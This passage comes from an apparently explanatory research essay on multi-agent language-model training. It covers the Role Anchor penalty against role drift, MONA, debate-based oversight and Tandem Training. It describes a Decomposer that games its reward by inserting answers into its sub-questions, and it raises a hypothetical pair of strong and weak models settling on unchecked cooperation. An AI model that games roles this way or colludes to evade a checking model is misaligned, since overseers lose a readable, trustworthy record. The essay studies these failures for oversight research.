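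The penalty discourages training from removing the role prompt's effect, as a two-token example shows. Suppose that, before training, the prompt multiplies the odds of writing "#1" instead of "Nepal" by eight. The centred utilities are then +1.04 and −1.04. If training removes the prompt's effect, both become zero and the penalty is 1.08.

The Decomposer's behaviour can change even when the penalty is zero. If the odds of "#1" against "Nepal" started at 1 to 1 under the neutral prompt, they were 8 to 1 under the role prompt. Training could shift the neutral odds to 1 to 16 and the role odds to 1 to 2. The role prompt would still multiply the odds by eight, so the penalty would be zero, but the Decomposer would now write "Nepal" two times out of three. Role Anchor therefore also needs a behavioural test.

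#### Results and cost

The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs. The researchers set λ to 0.05 for the search system and 1 for the decomposition system.

| System | Measure | No anchor | Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Accuracy | 44.7 | 38.0 |
| Search | Accuracy with altered evidence | 58.9 | 86.9 |
| Search | Accuracy with an unrelated passage | 18.7 | 3.0 |
| Decomposition | Accuracy | 55.0 | 29.7 |
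| Decomposition | Sub-questions containing an answer | 59.6 | 14.3 |
| Decomposition | Accuracy without passages | 5.0 | 8.0 |

Both roles kept to their assigned behaviour, but this lowered accuracy by 6.7 points in one system and 25.3 points in the other. Some of the search system's drop may reflect how willing the Reader is to guess. Both accuracies are below 50% on yes-or-no questions, presumably because the Reader often declines to answer, as its prompt allows. A Reader that guesses more often will be right more often, even if it remembers nothing.

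In the decomposition system, ordinary training added 31 points and anchored training added 5.7. Cao and colleagues calculate that 86% of the gain disappeared, with a spread of 19 points across runs, and conclude that most of the apparent learning was role violation. That conclusion assumes the anchor blocked only the violation, but it might also have blocked useful changes to the sub-questions. A more direct test would be to replace each inserted answer in the drifted Decomposer's output with its numbered reference and measure how well the Solver does.

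Comparisons of successive weight updates leave the same doubt. Cao and colleagues defined a "drift direction" as the average unanchored update during the period of fastest drift. The cosine similarity between unanchored updates and this direction was 0.50 for decomposition and 0.22 for search, while for anchored updates it was close to zero in both. But some of this alignment is automatic, because the direction is itself an average of unanchored updates. The direction also includes anything useful that the model learned in that period.

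A weak anchor may be enough for the search system. In a comparison of anchor strengths, setting λ to 0.02 raised accuracy with altered evidence from 75% to 90% and ordinary accuracy from 34% to 41%. But the unanchored runs in the main experiment reached 44.7% ordinary accuracy, so the gain in ordinary accuracy may not be real. For decomposition, accuracy fell at intermediate values of λ and partly recovered, to 35%, at the highest value.

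The anchor added about 22% to training time for the search system and 18% for decomposition. It requires access to the model's weights and token probabilities, so it can't be used with models available only through a paid interface. It also requires a role prompt that works before training. On the untrained Reader, the role prompt raised accuracy with altered evidence only from 58.0% to 65.9%. The prompt was not tested on the frozen copy used for the anchor, which had already gone through supervised training.

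In a system with a hint-writer and a solver, applying Role Anchor to the solver would resemble freezing its willingness to follow hints while letting it improve at mathematics. If the solver used hints at the start, the hint-writer's reward would continue to depend on its hints, but the solver would also keep following bad ones.

### Critics, debaters and readers who always agree

Several proposals for overseeing AI systems depend on one model's output informing another's judgement. In debate, two models argue before a judge, and in decomposition schemes, a model breaks a hard task into parts that a weaker overseer can follow. In such schemes, the overseer needs both a correct final answer and an understandable record of how the system reached it. Role drift in the Decomposer is a small example of accuracy rising as that record gets worse.

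These schemes often reward a model for convincing its reader, so the signal can be lost in almost the opposite way to being ignored. *MONA* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah) describes a training method that aims for agents whose long-term plans follow strategies humans can predict. It rewards each step based on an overseer's approval, given in advance, instead of the step's eventual results.

In the discussion of this method, one commenter proposed that a stronger model advise a weaker, trusted model, which would act on the advice. The stronger model would earn reward when the weaker one liked its advice, and the weaker one would learn from the results. Another participant objected that the weaker model would learn to accept everything and would stop restraining the stronger one. The proposer replied that every piece of advice would then earn full reward, so the stronger model would have nothing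 to learn from and might produce impressive nonsense. The revised objection was that the pair could settle on the stronger model proposing whatever earns the most reward and the weaker model carrying it out.

Both outcomes are possible in principle, though nobody in the discussion offered an experiment. If the advice got worse once the weaker model accepted everything, the weaker model would have a reason to become selective again, which would restore the signal.

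In the running example, half the hints are good, and the signal variance depends heavily on what the hint-writer's reward measures. The last two columns give the variance when the reward is the final outcome and when it is the reader's acceptance.

| Reader | Success rate | Signal variance, outcome | Signal variance, acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every hint | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows every hint | 60% | 0.09 | 0 |
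| Follows only good hints | 75% | 0.0225 | 0.25 |

A writer rewarded for the outcome gets the strongest signal from a reader that follows every hint, because good and bad hints both have their full effect. If the writer is rewarded for acceptance instead, such a reader gives it no signal, as with the verifier that approved every answer. A reader that can tell good hints from bad gives the best results. It weakens the outcome signal by protecting the answer from bad hints, but it gives a writer rewarded for acceptance the most to learn from.

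A critic or debater rewarded for persuasion needs a reader whose verdict depends on the quality of the arguments. A high acceptance rate is not evidence of this, and neither is a strong reward signal. A reader that accepts confident arguments and rejects hesitant ones also gives different arguments different rewards, but training on those rewards would teach the critic or debater to sound confident.

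One suggestion for supplying MONA's approval is to have debaters argue before a human about which reasoning step is best. A judge model learns to imitate the human's decisions, and the debaters learn to convince the judge. Unlike the solver in earlier examples, the judge would not earn more task reward by ignoring the debaters. But if the human disregarded the arguments, the judge would learn to do the same, and the debaters would then have as little to learn from as a hint-writer whose hints are ignored.

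### Tandem training

A frozen reader can also help keep a strong model's explanations readable. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) defines a solution as intelligible to a weaker model if that model can take over at random points without causing failure. During training, a strong "senior" model and a frozen, usually weaker "junior" write each solution together, with a coin toss before each word to decide which model writes it. A program checks the final answer, and only the senior learns. After training, the senior works alone.

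The junior cannot learn to ignore the senior's text or learn the senior's private habits. If unfamiliar notation leads the junior into a mistake, the solution fails, so training rewards the senior for writing text the junior can continue. West and colleagues do not need to define clear writing or describe how the two models differ.

The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and versions of Llama 2 with seven billion weights. The senior had supervised training on GSM8K and solved 39% of the test problems, compared with 24% for the junior. It had also learned the dataset's notation, which repeats each calculation inside double angle brackets and which the junior did not use. Within 20 updates, the share of the senior's solutions with this notation fell from 99% to zero, and its accuracy stayed above the junior's. In other runs the junior worked in German, French, Bulgarian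 or Serbian, and the senior adopted that language.

Imitation may explain part of this. The training code made every word of a successful joint solution more likely, including the junior's words, which were about half of the text. This would have taught the senior some of the junior's style even if the senior's wording had no effect on the junior's success. West and colleagues mention leaving the junior's words out of the update as an option, but they kept them in for simplicity. Leaving them out would show how much the incentive to be understood contributes.

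The junior's ability to continue a solution is also only a proxy for a person's ability to check it. The two models came from the same family, and the notation that disappeared was harmless. However, the method does tie the reward to whether the junior can use the text, which ordinary training on final answers leaves out.

### Would the output help if the reader used it?

The choice between removing a role and repairing its connection to the reader depends on whether its output would help if the reader used it. Like the training log proposed earlier, a test of this needs a frozen reader known to use messages, such as a copy saved earlier in training. The test compares how well that reader does with the role's current messages, with messages from a stronger writer, and with none.

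If the current messages help this reader, the role is producing useful output and the original reader has stopped using it. If only the stronger writer's messages help, the role is worth keeping, but its writer needs training, perhaps starting with imitation. If neither helps, and the role has no purpose other than improving the score, the designer should remove it.

If a role does have another purpose, the test must measure that purpose. Altering the documents tests a Reader, and giving a solution to a weaker model tests how well the solution explains. The anchored Decomposer still needs such a test. Its sub-questions led to only 29.7% accuracy, but the Solver that used them had half a billion weights, and Cao and colleagues note that abstract sub-questions often exceed its ability. Giving the same sub-questions to a more capable Solver would show whether the decomposition was poor or the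 original Solver was too weak to use it.
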